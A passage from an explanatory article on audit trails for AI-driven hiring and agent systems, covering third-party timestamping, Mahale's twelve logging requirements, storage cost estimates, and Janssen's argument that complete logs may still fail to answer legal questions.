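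A freeze can't restore deleted records, so it would have come too late for the clerk. An employer could make a timely freeze more likely by stating in each rejection email that software scored the application and how long the records will be kept.

### Storing evidence with a third party

An independent party can hold either the records or just their hashes, which take little space and reveal little. Under *Mandato*, the company seals a batch of log entries at regular intervals and has an outside service timestamp the seal. In the planned version, that service would have *qualified* status under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic trust services, so courts would presume that the sealed data was intact. This approach is based on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Zhang says protects billions of website certificates.

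*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* also suggests a ledger run by a neutral party for several companies. If the ledger held full encrypted copies, the clerk's parsed CV would survive even if the software firm deleted its log or went bankrupt. But the operator would hold CVs from many employers, making it an attractive target for thieves, and somebody would have to pay it. The ledger would also lack any records a company never sent. For ordinary recruitment, it seems better to store only the hashes outside the companies and add a full copy when somebody complains.

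### Mahale's twelve requirements

Mahale lists what companies would have to record to show which step caused an outcome. The list has levels that build on one another, starting from level 0, the records that result from the AI Act's documentation and logging rules.

| Level | Requirement | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1: put the steps in order | R1 | An identifier for the whole process, the order of steps, and which step fed which |
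| | R2 | The type of each step, such as a model call or a search |
| | R3 | Inputs and outputs, or their hashes with the content still retrievable |
| | R4 | The rule that produced the final decision, with no model involved in it |
| 2: rerun one step and hold the rest fixed | R5 | The key behind each random number, independent of the text |
| | R6 | The model's probabilities each time it chose a token |
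| | R7 | Model version, hardware and software |
| | R8 | Whether each tool is safe to run again |
| | R9 | Any outside information a tool read, and when |
| 3: let others challenge the result | R10 | Logs for as long as the technical documentation |
| | R11 | One company accountable for the whole record, or a shared code and a list of who holds what |
| | R12 | Whether each effect was positive or negative, and how often a derived figure was undefined |

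The software firm could meet most of level 1 alone, which would be enough to find the clerk's missing page. It would need R5, R6 and R7 from the model provider to meet level 2. Mahale considers R5 the most urgent because it takes no extra work to include when engineers design a system, and they can't add it afterwards.

R12 guards against misleading percentages. Suppose a retrieved document directly lowers a result by 0.10 but also causes a later step to raise it by 0.40. The total effect is +0.30, so the later step appears to account for 133% of that effect. A report that gave only the percentage would hide the document's two opposing effects.

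R10 is the hardest requirement to defend for recruitment. It would mean keeping records of rejected applicants for ten years, which is hard to reconcile with data protection law's limits on storage. Mahale acknowledges not analysing this conflict. Deleting the CVs and keeping their hashes wouldn't satisfy R3, which requires the content to remain available. Keeping the records for a year, and suspending deletion if someone complains, would suit the clerk's case better. Nobody has yet tried to meet the full specification, and Mahale has reasoned about the costs but not measured them.

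### What it would cost to store

Suppose a screening firm scores a million applications a year, with one model call each, and keeps the records for 12 months. The sizes below are assumptions, except the figure of 512 bytes per logged event, which comes from *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

| Record | Per application | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed CV | 6 KB | 6 GB |
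| Instructions and retrieved documents | 20 KB | 20 GB |
| Reply, score and summary | 2 KB | 2 GB |
| Encrypted reasoning | 20 KB | 20 GB |
| Ten logged events with hashes | 5 KB | 5 GB |
| Total | 53 KB | 53 GB |

At an assumed 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, a full year of records would cost about $1.33 a month to store, and ten years of records would cost about $13 a month.

For Mahale's R6, however, storing every probability in two bytes takes 200 MB per application if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per reply. A million applications would need 200 TB, which would cost about $5,000 a month to store. A summary of the probabilities would take much less space but could make the analysis less precise.

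Disk space is therefore a poor reason not to keep the parsed CV. The larger cost is the staff time needed to set up the log, protect it and answer requests for it, which could burden an employer with ten employees. The software firm can do most of that work once for all its customers. It should encrypt the text, store it apart from the ordinary logs and record who opens it, because a leak of a million CVs from a central store would do far more damage than a leak of one employer's folder.

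### When a complete log doesn't answer the question

Janssen argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a complete, unaltered log can still fail to settle a legal question. The log must also identify events in terms that the law uses, such as "protected data", and show whatever relation between events the answer depends on, such as whether one piece of information came from another.

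| Legal question | What a plain log shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave a controlled environment? | The system sent something | What kind of data it was, and whether it went outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action took place | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
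| Was delegated authority valid? | An agent used a permission | Its scope and dates, and whether anyone had withdrawn it |

In the barrier example, one agent at a company is allowed to read confidential deal documents, and another is allowed to write to the trading desk. A log of every action would mark each one "allowed" and show nothing wrong, even if the message to the trading desk contained secrets from the documents.

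The clerk's lawyer would face the second question. Besides the batch rejection, the log would need to show whether the recruiter's account could override a score and how long the CVs had been available. Recording more rejections wouldn't supply that information.

The criterion covers only yes-or-no questions about particular events. Janssen excludes fairness and discrimination, so even an ideal record of the clerk's application couldn't show whether the tool disadvantages older people, which would take figures on many applicants. A record can also meet the criterion and still be false. Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different records, but the paper reports no results. If experts with a plain log did as well as those with the fullest record, the criterion would be wrong or trivial for those cases.

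Better records could also become a substitute for fixing the tool. The software firm could have compared the number of pages in the PDF with the number its parser passed on, and held back any application where the two numbers differed. This check would take a few lines of code and would have prevented the clerk's rejection, which even a perfect log would only have recorded.

Records can help prevent mistakes if the system checks them before it acts. Kainan and Hershman propose that companies block a software change when the signed record of how an agent made it is missing or fails a check. They describe their system's components but report no results from its use, and they warn that a valid signature doesn't prove that a record is complete or true. A hiring tool could similarly refuse to send a rejection until its record showed that every page of the CV had arrived and that a recruiter had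 opened it, although the recruiter might not have read it.
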